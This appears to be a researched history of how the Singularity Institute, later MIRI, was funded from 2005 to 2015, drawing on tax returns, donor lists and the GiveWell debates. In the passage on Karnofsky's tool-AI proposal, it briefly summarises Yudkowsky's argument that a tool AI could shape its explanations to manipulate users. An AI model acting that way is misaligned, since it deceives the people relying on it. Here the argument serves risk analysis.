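# How the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) was funded, 2012 to 2016: from Peter Thiel to effective altruist donors

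## The institute and its donors before 2012

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research charity in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, or SIAI, until January 2013. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, and its stated purpose in early tax returns was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By "Friendly", the founders meant that the AI would have benevolent goals. In April 2001 Yudkowsky announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that the institute had become a public charity, so American donors could deduct their gifts from taxable income. For its first decade, most of its money came from a few rich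 individuals. By 2016 it had several hundred smaller donors, its larger donors included some early holders of cryptocurrency, and it had received its first grant from a big grantmaker.

By 2011 most people who had heard of the institute knew it for its writing and events. Yudkowsky had published the Sequences, a long series of essays on human reasoning, and in February 2009 had used earlier blog posts to start LessWrong, a discussion forum where many visiting fellows first heard of the institute. From 2006 the institute also held an annual conference on the future of technology, the Singularity Summit. The 2010 meeting in San Francisco drew more than 600 people, according to MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010). In February 2011 staff told Holden Karnofsky (2011), co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that they were still laying the groundwork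 for building a Friendly AI, and that such a project could one day cost several million dollars a year.

### Peter Thiel and the matching drives

In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and by the end of the year it had the support of Peter Thiel, the investor who had co-founded PayPal. Thiel matched other people's donations dollar for dollar, up to $100,000, in a fundraising drive that Timelines dates from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. The drive reached that limit. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors on 13 February 2006.

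The match doubled the effect of a small gift only if Thiel would otherwise have kept the matching money or spent it on something the donor cared about less. If he had meant to give the institute $100,000 that winter in any case, someone who sent $100 in January 2006 added only $100. Thiel's seat on the advisory board suggests that his support did not depend on small donations, though it does not prove this. The match also had a ceiling, which the drive reached, so if one donor had stayed away, another's gift would probably have drawn the same matching dollar. A match can still bring in new money, since it gives people a deadline and a reason to act, and small gifts had a separate value to the institute under the US tax rules for public charities.

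The institute announced a larger drive in May 2007. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described it as a $400,000 challenge backed by Thiel. But in its announcement, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, the institute thanked "our matching fund donors" in the plural, and the tax returns list $125,000 from Thiel for that year. Robert Zahra gave $123,000 in 2007 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. The three men may have been the challenge's backers, since their gifts total $323,000, but this is a guess.

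By then the institute usually raised money through matching drives. Donors reported in the comments on the LessWrong post *The Last Days of the Singularity Challenge* that a drive in early 2010 had reached its $100,000 goal. The appeal identified the matchers only as "our matching donors", so it is unclear whether Thiel was one of them. Late that year he held an evening event for wealthy Silicon Valley guests to support eight unusual charities, including the institute. According to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes*, Thiel's foundation would match what each guest gave to each charity, up to $1,000, until New Year's Day. Xconomy's reporter guessed that 200 people came. If so, the institute could have received at most $200,000 from Thiel through the offer, and only if every guest gave it the full $1,000.

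In the February 2011 interview, staff told Karnofsky that the institute had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel had given $250,000 of that, or between 36% and 50%. Some of Thiel's $250,000 may have been matching money from the evening for the eight charities.

### What the tax returns show

Most of what outsiders can learn about the institute's finances in these years comes from Form 990, the public return that US charities file each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It lists income by type, spending, assets and officers' pay. Small charities may file a shorter version, Form 990-EZ, as the institute did for 2002, 2003, 2004 and 2008. The returns show much less about who gave the money. The checklist in the IRS's *Form 990* (2010) includes Schedule B, a schedule of contributors, but the public copy normally omits their names.

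A private foundation must name each grantee and the amount given on its public tax return, Form 990-PF. The Thiel Foundation's *Form 990-PF* (2015), which covers 2014, lists MIRI as a grantee. The return would not show any gifts Thiel made from his own account.

In spring 2011 a LessWrong reader, Brandon Reinhart, checked the institute's returns for 2002 to 2009. Reinhart had no tie to the institute and had never given it money, but had just pledged to pay for somebody's place at one of its training camps and wanted to know whether to give more. Reinhart copied the figures into a spreadsheet and compared each year's closing balance with the next year's opening one. There were two discrepancies, one of a few dollars and one of $70,179 between the 2005 and 2006 returns. The larger one seemed to come from programme costs that the institute had not deducted in full, and later returns agreed with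 the corrected balance.

Reinhart (2011) concluded in *SIAI—An Examination* that Thiel and several other big donors supplied most of the institute's revenue, and that the rise in donations from 2006 on resulted from their arrival. Reinhart had expected to find a broad base of small donations. The first draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), was blunter. It described the institute as "heavily dependent" on Thiel, warned that losing any major donor would force it to cut its services, and urged LessWrong readers to help it find other sources of revenue. The final version dropped the warning about losing a donor but kept the wish for a broader base.

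The institute had run a surplus in every year except 2008, but its assets would not have covered a year of spending at the current rate. A theft had reduced those assets. On its 2009 return, the institute reported a loss of $118,803, nearly a fifth of that year's gross receipts of $631,794. Timelines quotes a statement that a contractor had misappropriated the money and that this was discovered in November 2009, but another entry in the same chronology attributes the theft to two former employees. An intern, Amy Willey, uncovered it, and the institute hired her the next month as chief compliance officer. According to a commenter on Reinhart's post, the institute pressed criminal charges and gave board members online access to its bank accounts. The commenter also said that the board had turned over and that three of its five members were now major recent donors.

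Reinhart's list of donors is incomplete. The figure for Thiel's 2006 gift comes from a conversation with the institute, those for the 2010 gifts from its website, and most of the others from its 2009 tax return. That return was unusually informative because it disclosed the donations from 2006 to 2009 that counted as "excess" under the public support test.

The test, in Schedule A of Form 990, is there to separate charities with wide backing from those that are really the project of one or two rich people. It takes a charity's total support over five years and discounts whatever any one donor gave above 2% of that total. What remains is public support:

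public support fraction = (sum over donors of the smaller of the donor's gifts and 2% of total support) ÷ total support

A charity passes outright if the fraction is at least one third. Between 10% and one third, it has to show by other evidence that it serves and answers to the public. Below 10%, it risks the stricter rules for private foundations. For example, a charity might have three donors who each give $500,000 over the five years and 500 who each give $2,000. Total support is $2.5 million, so each large donor counts for only $50,000, and the fraction is 46%. With half as many small donors, the fraction would be 31%, below one third, even though the large donors gave the same amount.

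This was a practical worry for an institute with Thiel as its main backer, and it makes the matching drives easier to justify. A small gift counted in full and made room for the institute to accept more from its largest supporters. A $100 donation therefore helped the institute in a way that Thiel's own money could not, even if it released no extra money from him.

### Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans

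The institute's winter drive had new backers in Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who matched gifts dollar for dollar, up to $125,000 between them, from 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011. Evans ran a start-up that made mobile applications and had given to the institute for years. Tallinn, an Estonian who had helped to found Skype, was a more recent supporter. In a statement for the announcement, he argued that humanity would have only one chance to get the transition to smarter machines right. He wrote that he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously as the institute did, so "it's worth following them across 10 time zones".

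A few weeks later, institute staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, and had found no one. They named Tallinn and Thiel as their two most impressive endorsers. Karnofsky, who had not known of Tallinn's support, replied that talking with him might help change GiveWell's mind about the institute.

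MIRI addressed the appeal to readers interested in "optimal philanthropy", which it defined as getting the greatest expected future benefit to humanity from each charitable dollar. This is close to the language of effective altruism, a movement then taking shape that tries to use evidence and argument to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of the institute's later donors came from that movement.

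### MIRI's list of contributors

The only public total for Thiel's giving is on MIRI's *Top Contributors* web page. The April 2026 version lists the Thiel Foundation first among past contributors, with $1,627,000. Tallinn, listed as a recent contributor, has given almost the same amount, $1,631,447, and Evans has given $639,196, but both continued giving for much longer.

The page has no dates, and it leaves out donors who gave less than $5,000 or did not wish to appear. The totals for recent contributors include "matching funds leveraged", which seems to mean that donors get credit for the matching money their gifts brought in as well as for the gifts themselves. If so, the same matching dollar could be counted twice, once for the donor whose gift brought it in and once for the donor who provided it. MIRI does not say whether the totals for past contributors, including Thiel's, follow the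 same rule. The page has no separate entry for Thiel as an individual, so either the foundation's total includes his personal gifts or the page omits them.

The gifts with a known date before 2012 are $100,000 in the first match, $125,000 in 2007 and $250,000 in the year to February 2011. Together they make $475,000, or 29% of the $1,627,000 total. The rest must be a mixture of gifts from the same years with no public date and later gifts, which continued until 2015.

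### The accounts for 2010 and 2011

At least the totals are clear for the last two years before the change of donors. They come from the institute's returns, as reproduced in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* in ProPublica's database of charity filings. No outside accountant's report supports them, since the reports in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* begin with 2012.

| | 2010 | 2011 |
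|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $756,002 | $664,211 |
| Summit and other programme income | $158,891 | $282,134 |
| Total revenue | $914,898 | $946,356 |
| Spending | $644,669 | $955,744 |
| Net assets at year's end | $439,831 | $430,443 |

The 2010 figures are higher than the rough ones staff had given Karnofsky, who put spending at about $500,000 a year. If Thiel gave all of his $250,000 in 2010, it made up a third of that year's contributions.

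In 2011 spending rose by 48% while contributions fell by 12%. Income from the Summit and other programmes grew enough to keep the year's loss to $9,388. The table shows the Summit's income in full but includes its costs in total spending, which makes the conference look more profitable than it was. Staff described the Summit in February 2011 as only slightly profitable, so most of the $282,134 in programme income probably went back into the event, which the institute sold at the end of 2012. Salaries and research depended on donations. At the 2011 rate of spending, the institute's net assets at the end of that year would have lasted a little over five months.

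## 2012 and 2013: GiveWell's criticism, the sale of the conference and the turn to research

GiveWell's doubts about the institute went back to at least June 2010. In a GiveWell (2010) post that month, Karnofsky wrote that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors, but was open to changing his mind and would attend that year's Summit. GiveWell then concentrated on areas such as international aid, and the institute fell outside its scope, although people repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it.

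At the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky asked staff whether the institute could do much more with more money, which charity evaluators call having room for more funding. Staff said they had no immediate plans for extra funds, though they were considering better premises. Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI could threaten human survival, but he doubted that the institute had the right team. He wanted achievements that an outsider could judge, such as patents or commercial products in harmless fields like speech recognition. Staff said they were trying to publish in academic journals. They were wary of patents and products because these might help somebody else build a dangerous AI first.

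Louie Helm, who became the institute's development director that September, later complained that Karnofsky had relied on an employee who did not know the institute's plans or finances. Karnofsky replied that the institute's president, Michael Vassar, had arranged the meeting, and that Vassar and Amy Willey had sent corrections to the notes. The answer about funding was probably accurate, because one of the institute's main new donors gave nearly the same answer three months later.

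That donor was Tallinn, who spoke with Karnofsky by phone on 10 May 2011. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. According to their record of the call (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn said that the institute seemed to have enough money for its current work. He knew only part of its research and thought its main contribution was to have pointed out the problem. But he put the chance that advanced AI would kill everyone in double digits, and compared the institute's work to the search for a cure for a terminal disease. Even if it was too early to build safety tools, he thought doing nothing was much worse. Karnofsky thought that building them so early was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. The two kept arguing by email until June, and Karnofsky worked out much of his later criticism in those emails.

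### Karnofsky's objections to the argument

On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky published a long post on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. GiveWell had started a programme called GiveWell Labs that could consider any kind of charity, so the institute was no longer outside its scope. Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined the institute as an intern in April 2011 and become its executive director that November, had read a draft. Karnofsky began the post by quoting Muehlhauser's comment that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing.

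As Karnofsky understood it, the institute's case concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. An AGI would act to maximise some measure of success, its utility function, and nobody would be able to stop it. Unless that function matched what humans want, the result would be a catastrophe, so somebody had to work out a theory of Friendly AI before anyone built an AGI.

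Karnofsky thought that following this theory would probably end in catastrophe too. Even if the institute designed a Friendly AGI and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. The proof might rest on a faulty definition of safety, the chosen values might have unforeseen consequences, or the machine might have a wrong model of the world. Nobody could find such errors by experiment before switching it on. Muehlhauser replied that the institute also considered the problem extremely hard, and had spent much of its effort showing people why their first solutions would fail. In his view, the objection counted against the institute only if there was a safer way to build AGI.

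Karnofsky believed that an AGI could be built as what he called a tool, rather than an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it calculates and displays the best route, and the driver decides what to do. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action itself. He argued that programmers can usually separate the two steps, so they could build an AGI that only displayed its conclusions, and use it to study safety before anyone built an agent. The institute seemed to assume that any AGI would be an agent. Karnofsky concluded that the institute's work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would increase that risk.

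Yudkowsky answered that the danger lay in calculating a plan as well as in carrying it out. A driver can check a route, but nobody could check the reasoning behind a plan that no human could have devised. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, for example, biologists would have to take it on trust. If the designers required plans that users understood or liked, the program would select its explanations for their effect on the user, and some ways of producing that effect would be harmful. Preventing this would take the same specialists that the institute hoped to recruit. Yudkowsky added that no leading AI researcher had regarded tools as the obvious solution, so the institute had not been negligent for not discussing them.

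In 2011 Tallinn had raised a different difficulty, that anyone who owned such a tool could turn it into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queried it for the best next step and then took that step. Karnofsky had granted that this was probably true, but he thought even a greedy owner would have good reason not to let the machine act on its own. They therefore disagreed partly about how people would behave. If several groups had powerful tools and competed with one another, as Tallinn expected, one of them might well take the risk.

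Karnofsky also doubted that the future would look anything like the institute's scenario. He thought specialised programs might improve so much before AGI arrived that any theory from 2012 would be useless by then. He saw a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. Muehlhauser replied that the case for the institute required only that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds. He added that part of the researchers' job would be to judge which work was likely to stay relevant.

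Karnofsky agreed that his objection had less force against this broader mission, but he thought the mission's breadth made the institute harder to fund. Donors can check whether an organisation has completed a narrow task, but they have to trust its people if it promises to reduce the risks of AI in general.

### The institute's record

Karnofsky did not trust the institute. He saw few impressive endorsements, no clear goals that donors could use to measure progress, and little evidence for the staff's apparent belief that they were unusually rational. He also thought that a theft as large as the one in 2009 pointed to a serious failure of hiring or internal controls. The staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts, rationality training and popular books, although the institute's stated purpose was to develop Friendly AI.

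Supporters had pointed Karnofsky to endorsements from the inventor Ray Kurzweil and from Thiel, the institute's largest donor, but he had found no public statement in which either man agreed with the institute's specific views. Thiel seemed to favour faster innovation in general, which fit poorly with the belief that AGI would be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky thought it possible that both men supported the institute because of the Summit, or to encourage interest in ambitious technology, rather than for its main purpose.

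Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He wrote that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements, that its staff had often overestimated their own rationality, and that its leaders had managed it badly many times. But he defended its choice of activities. He argued that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that the institute had to build a community of supporters before it could get either.

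In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser argued that reform was already under way. The institute had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly. It had also released a strategic plan and begun publishing monthly progress reports. Much of this was ordinary good practice, and Muehlhauser, who had no management experience, said he had mostly read what experts advised and done it. When he phoned the institute's advisors after his appointment, most of them said nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

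A reader commented under *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* that a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without an outside audit. The institute replied that it was hiring a bookkeeper to get its accounts ready to pass an audit, and that donors could earmark gifts for that purpose. It also said that many charities hide thefts, but that its board had decided to report this theft even though it expected donors to punish the institute for doing so. MIRI's published accountants' reports begin with 2012.

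### The case for withholding money

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because the future of humanity was at stake. He rejected this as a form of "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which someone extracts money by promising an enormous but extremely unlikely reward. The institute's leaders also rejected the argument, but they claimed that the probability of a large impact was not tiny.

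Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute and also argued that, given its finances at the time, donors would probably help its mission more by withholding money, since the loss would give it a reason to improve. They could instead put their gifts into a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which the donor recommends later grants, and reserve the money for work on threats to human survival. He wanted the institute to have less funding than it had, but not to lose all of it.

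Muehlhauser objected that the charity holding such a fund has no legal duty to follow the donor's wishes. He also thought reforming the institute would be easier than starting a new organisation, and reform cost money. But Yudkowsky had earlier claimed, in the comments under Karnofsky's post, that the recent improvements needed more money than the institute had in earlier years. Muehlhauser had doubted this and listed several improvements that cost very little.

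Yudkowsky's later explanation of what he had meant is better evidence against withholding donations. He admitted that he had been unable to run the institute and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. The institute survived long enough to find Muehlhauser only because money kept coming in, enough for it to risk paying him before anyone knew he would become director. If donors had followed Karnofsky's advice in 2011, they might have prevented the reforms he wanted. But Yudkowsky's explanation also supports Karnofsky's complaint about incentives, because donors had for years funded an organisation that its own founder considered badly run.

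### The sale of the Summit

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit. The organisation ran courses on new technologies for students and business leaders, and Kurzweil was its co-founder and chancellor. The deal included the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org, so the institute had to find a new name. Muehlhauser said the money would help the institute expand its technical research, and that it was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

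The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) called this the biggest shift in its operations since the Summit began. The institute had already handed its rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. It now planned to spend a much larger share of its funds on research and to put most of the sale proceeds into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team".

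These changes addressed Karnofsky's complaint that the institute's activities did not match its goals, but they may not have been a response to it, since Muehlhauser had always presented the years of community building as preparation for research. With the sale, the institute also lost a way to attract donors. In his reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser had praised the Summit for attracting people like Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and a board member.

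Neither announcement included the price. The institute's tax returns, as ProPublica reproduces them, list income from asset sales of $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, after none in 2010 or 2011. If all of it came from this deal, Singularity University paid about $700,000. That is nearly three times what Thiel gave in the year to February 2011, and more than the institute received from all its donors in 2011. The web address still led to the institute's own site on 4 July 2013, according to Timelines, but Singularity University was running it by 4 August. This would fit a sale in stages, though some of the 2013 income may have come from other assets.

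### The winter drive and the new strategy

At the same time, the institute was raising money from individuals. Its winter drive, which ran until 5 January 2013, matched donations dollar for dollar up to $115,000. Eight people provided the matching money: long-standing donors Evans and Rob Zahra, along with Michael Blume, Kevin Fischer, Mihály Barasz, Jeff Bone, Guy Srinivasan and Alexei Andreev. Thiel had matched the first drive alone, and Tallinn and Evans had shared the match of 2010–11. The average share was now about $14,000, so the institute could run a drive of similar size without a very rich backer.

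Some of the eight were close to the institute's work. Barasz, a Google employee, had just spent a week at its Berkeley headquarters with Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Paul Christiano, working on a mathematical problem in Friendly AI. The institute had arranged the workshop partly to find out whether a small team could make progress on such problems. The participants thought their result was worth one to three papers.

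On 30 January 2013 the institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a strategy post on 13 April, Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It held five more workshops that year. Several people who had worked on the older activities left, including Willey, who had produced the Summit, and Michael Anissimov, the media director.

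Karnofsky stayed in touch and met MIRI's staff again in October 2013. In *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, Muehlhauser described a series of small trials to see what worked. One was writing grant applications.

### The accounts for 2012 and 2013

| | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $1,006,055 | $1,329,419 |
| Summit and other programme income | $295,086 | $1,203 |
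| Asset sales | $332,324 | $365,806 |
| Total revenue | $1,633,946 | $1,722,383 |
| Spending | $1,314,099 | $702,093 |
| Net assets at year's end | $752,290 | $1,778,189 |

Donations grew despite Karnofsky's advice to withhold money, rising by 51% in 2012 and by another 32% in 2013, to twice their 2011 level. They might have risen faster without his post, or some donors may have given more because of the reforms. The totals do not separate these effects or show how much of the money came from Thiel.

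MIRI's spending fell by 47% in 2013, its first year under the new strategy. If the Summit still roughly broke even, its end cut costs by nearly $300,000. Pay for officers and other staff fell by about $127,000, though some of that pay may have been for work on the conference. MIRI saved much of its income that year to hire researchers later.

Asset sales account for about half of the two years' combined surplus. Without them, the institute would have lost $12,477 in 2012 but still had a surplus of about $654,000 in 2013. At the end of 2011, its net assets would have covered a little over five months of spending. By the end of 2013, they would have covered two and a half years at the new, lower rate of spending.

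## 2014 and 2015: the last Thiel gifts and the donors who followed

Thiel was still one of MIRI's largest donors in the winter of 2013–14, when he offered up to $250,000 to match other people's gifts. MIRI encouraged people who had given it less than $5,000 to give or pledge at least that much, because Thiel would match their gifts three to one, in effect paying MIRI to find other large donors. He matched other gifts one to one. The drive reached its limit.

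MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists $250,000 from Thiel, presumably for this match, out of about $1.66 million in total between March 2013 and February 2014. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) covers calendar year 2014, when the Thiel Foundation gave about $150,000, plus $100,000 to match that year's winter drive. The reviews overlap by two months, so part of the $150,000 may be from the previous winter's match.

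Thiel had also given $250,000 in the year to February 2011, which was between 36% and 50% of the institute's income that year. Other people later gave more, so the same sum was about 15% of MIRI's funding in 2013–14 and 20% of its contributions in 2014.

Timelines dates the end of Thiel's support to 2015, but MIRI's records suggest 2014. The November 2021 version of MIRI's contributor list counts donors as recent if they gave at least $500 in 2015 or later, and it lists the Thiel Foundation as a past contributor. The two dates may refer to the same gift, if the foundation promised its last match in 2014 and paid it in January 2015. MIRI's winter fundraisers ran through December and January, and in 2014 it began to record income when donors promised it rather than when they paid. Its tax return for that year, as the charity-data website Civic Intelligence reproduces it, shows $307,971 not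 yet received on 31 December.

The gifts with a known date now total $825,000 to $975,000, or 51% to 60% of the $1,627,000 that MIRI credits to the foundation.

### Thiel's later account

MIRI's review of 2014 lists Thiel's gifts among its largest sources of money and does not indicate that they were the last. MIRI still thanks the foundation on its contributor list, among supporters who "helped get us to where we are today". Thiel gave his explanation years later.

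In a talk at the Oxford Union, transcribed in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), Thiel remembered the institute as a group that had wanted faster technological progress, with a little caution. By 2015, he said, its people no longer seemed to be "pushing the AI thing as fast as before", and it had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He thought it had moved from transhumanism, the hope of improving human beings through technology, towards a Luddite wish to slow AI down. Thiel was describing his impression of the group rather than his donations, so it is an inference that this was why he stopped giving.

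Later events may also have shaped Thiel's memory of 2015. He said that a post by Yudkowsky from April 2022, about helping humanity "die with slightly more dignity", had finally confirmed his suspicion. But the institute was already cautious in February 2011, when its staff were wary of patents and products, and Thiel kept giving for more than three years after that. Since Karnofsky had noticed the mismatch by 2012, the disagreement was probably an old one that came to matter more to Thiel.

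Thiel was not yet avoiding effective altruists in 2013, when he spoke at their first summit, according to *Thiel on AI and racing with China*. He later became hostile to them. *EA as Antichrist* quotes him as expecting the Antichrist to present himself as a great humanitarian and "an effective altruist". According to that post, he argues that the Antichrist will promise peace and safety but create a stagnant global state, and that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. Believing this would be a good reason not to fund MIRI, but the remark isn't evidence of what Thiel believed in 2014. The headline quotation from The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025) is also too vague to show when he changed his mind.

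### Jed McCaleb's cryptocurrency

The largest gift of these years came from Jed McCaleb, who had created the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and the payment network Ripple, and was made in XRP, Ripple's digital currency. On 18 January 2014, MIRI (2014) announced that McCaleb had "recently" made the donation and that it was the largest in its history, if valued at the exchange rate at the time of the gift. *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* (Southurst, 2014) reported the news the next day, and Timelines dates the gift to about January 2014.

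McCaleb must have given the XRP by the end of 2013. MIRI began 2014 with $512,105 in "other securities", a line of the tax return where it later reported its bitcoin. If the gift had arrived in January 2014, that year's return would include a non-cash donation of about half a million dollars. The only non-cash donation it lists is for $104,822, which matches a second, smaller gift of XRP that McCaleb made in 2014. MIRI counted the large gift, which it valued at about $525,000, as income for 2013.

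MIRI now had more XRP than it thought sensible to hold, so it offered to sell some to its supporters. By 27 March 2014 it had sold about a quarter of its XRP for about $227,000. That quarter had been worth about $131,000 when McCaleb gave it, so MIRI made nearly $100,000 on these early sales. But over the whole year it sold assets for $871,600 that it had entered in its books at $1,000,929, a loss of $129,329.

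MIRI's ordinary investments cannot explain the loss, because they gained about $97,000 that year, including interest and dividends. The price of XRP must have fallen a long way before MIRI sold the rest. On the tax return, about $59,000 of the $97,000 came from interest, dividends and gains on investments that MIRI still held, which leaves about $38,000 of profit on ordinary investments that it sold. By this rough estimate, MIRI lost about $167,000 on cryptocurrency, and McCaleb's two gifts, worth $630,000 when he made them, brought in about $460,000.

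According to MIRI, the first donation let its research programme grow sooner than Muehlhauser had planned. Two full-time researchers, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, joined in April 2014.

### The individual donors

In summer 2014 MIRI raised about $400,000 in a matching drive, including $200,000 in matching funds from Tallinn, Evans and Richard Schwall. Evans, whom MIRI identifies as a co-founder of Linc Global, was by then chairman of MIRI's board. Schwall was the founder and main funder of the organisation Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens. By November 2021 Evans had given MIRI $564,197 and Schwall had given $473,730.

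Loren Merritt, a developer of the x264 video software, had given $750,000, more than either of them. MIRI's list shows only that at least $500 of this came in 2015 or later, so most of the money may have come after this period.

MIRI describes these donors by their work, and its lists do not record whether they considered themselves effective altruists. There is better evidence about its larger donors as a group, because in early 2014 MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it. Of about 35 who replied, 21 had found it through Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he wrote earlier, and four through his fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Nearly all gave partly because they thought MIRI's mission was highly important, and about half also mentioned the new technical research.

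An anonymous donor in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014) had looked at MIRI's papers and checked some facts, but mostly to confirm a decision they had already made based on discussions on LessWrong. Brandon Reinhart, the LessWrong reader who examined the institute's accounts in 2011, had never given it money at that point, but by 2021 he had donated $50,050.

So LessWrong brought in more of the larger donors than the effective altruism movement did, although many people belonged to both. MIRI found it very difficult to win donors who had not already spent time around effective altruism, rationality or the risks of AI, and it planned to direct new contacts to those communities before asking them for money. Its staff gave four talks at effective altruist gatherings in 2014. In a fundraising appeal on the movement's online forum, Soares (2015) thanked readers "for being effective altruists".

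MIRI also raised about $175,000 in 2014 through SV Gives, a one-day fundraiser. About $63,000 of this came from prizes and from matching donors who would not normally have supported MIRI. Evans or Tallinn might have given their matching money anyway, but MIRI probably would not have received most of the $63,000 otherwise. A small gift that day could therefore have a larger effect than one during an ordinary drive. Many donors were new, and others were lapsed donors who returned with small gifts.

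### Tallinn's part

Tallinn gave less in these years than one might expect from his later totals. He gave $100,000 in the year to February 2014, about 6% of MIRI's funding, and then contributed his part of the summer match.

MIRI's November 2021 list credits Tallinn with $1,085,447. Two grants that Timelines records for 2020, of $280,000 and $543,000, would account for most of this and leave $262,447 for all other years. His earlier gifts fit within that sum. They total about $229,000, including the $100,000, if he paid half of the $125,000 match in 2010–11 and a third of the 2014 match. He may have given less than the list shows, since MIRI's totals include matching funds that a donor's gifts brought in.

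Tallinn could, however, have given as much as $805,447 outside 2020 if MIRI had not yet counted the larger 2020 grant in November 2021. By April 2026 his total on MIRI's list had risen by $546,000, almost exactly the size of that grant. This seems less likely, because MIRI had had a year to record the grant, but only a contributor list from 2014 or 2015 would settle it. Even the higher figure would average about $80,000 a year over a decade, compared with the $250,000 Thiel gave in 2014.

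### Money through other organisations

MIRI began applying for grants in late 2013 but had received none by the following April. Some money from the effective altruism movement and related groups later reached it through other organisations. Raising for Effective Giving, which asks poker players to donate part of their winnings to charities it considers effective, had given MIRI $204,167 by 2021. MIRI's donor list does not show how much of that came in 2014 and 2015.

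The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn and others founded in 2014 to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, had given $250,252. A statement quoted in Timelines credits the Singularity Summit, the conference MIRI sold in 2012, with "a key causal role" in getting another of the institute's founders, the physicist Max Tegmark, interested.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico, and over the following months it started a grants programme with $10 million from Elon Musk and $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy. Soares became MIRI's director that June, when Muehlhauser left for Open Philanthropy. Soares reported that MIRI's researchers had received money from four of the grants and led the work on two. The $250,252 probably came from this programme. According to the return that Civic Intelligence reproduces, MIRI was waiting for $219,000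 in pledges and grants at the end of 2015, compared with none a year earlier.

If the Future of Life Institute paid all its grants from a single pool, 89% of the money it gave MIRI came from Musk and 11%, or about $27,000, came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy would then have supported MIRI indirectly before making its own grant.

### The drives of 2015

Soares ran his first drive in the summer of 2015 without a match. He explained that the large donors who would normally match gifts were giving directly to the drive. This supports the suspicion that small donors' gifts had never drawn much extra money from large donors. In place of a match, he set five targets and described what MIRI would do if it reached each one.

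| Target | What MIRI would do |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Keep a year's spending in reserve and hire one to three more researchers |
| $500,000 | Expand to ten core researchers and start side projects |
| $1.5 million | Recruit mathematicians from around the world and make better job offers |
| $3 million | Strengthen basic operations, hold specialised conferences and build larger reserves |
| $6 million | Start a second research team with a different approach |

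Four years earlier, staff had told Karnofsky they had no immediate plans for extra money. Donors could now use the new targets to see how much room there was for more funding and to judge what their own gift might add.

The drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400. It was MIRI's largest drive up to then and passed the second target, but it reached only 42% of the third. The winter drive that followed raised less than $589,248, since *MIRI update and fundraising case* describes a 2016 drive that raised that amount as MIRI's second-biggest to date.

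### The accounts for 2014 and 2015

| | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $1,237,556 | $1,584,114 |
| Book sales | $6,794 | $21,947 |
| Gain or loss on asset sales | −$129,329 | $4,040 |
| Total revenue | $1,127,845 | $1,659,357 |
| Spending | $947,787 | $1,652,563 |
| Net assets at year's end | $2,186,119 | $2,256,838 |

MIRI had hoped to raise $1.7 million in the year from March 2014. It fell well short, and Muehlhauser wrote that he had chosen to spend his time recruiting researchers instead of fundraising. He added that, excluding McCaleb's gifts, donations had grown slightly from 2013 to 2014.

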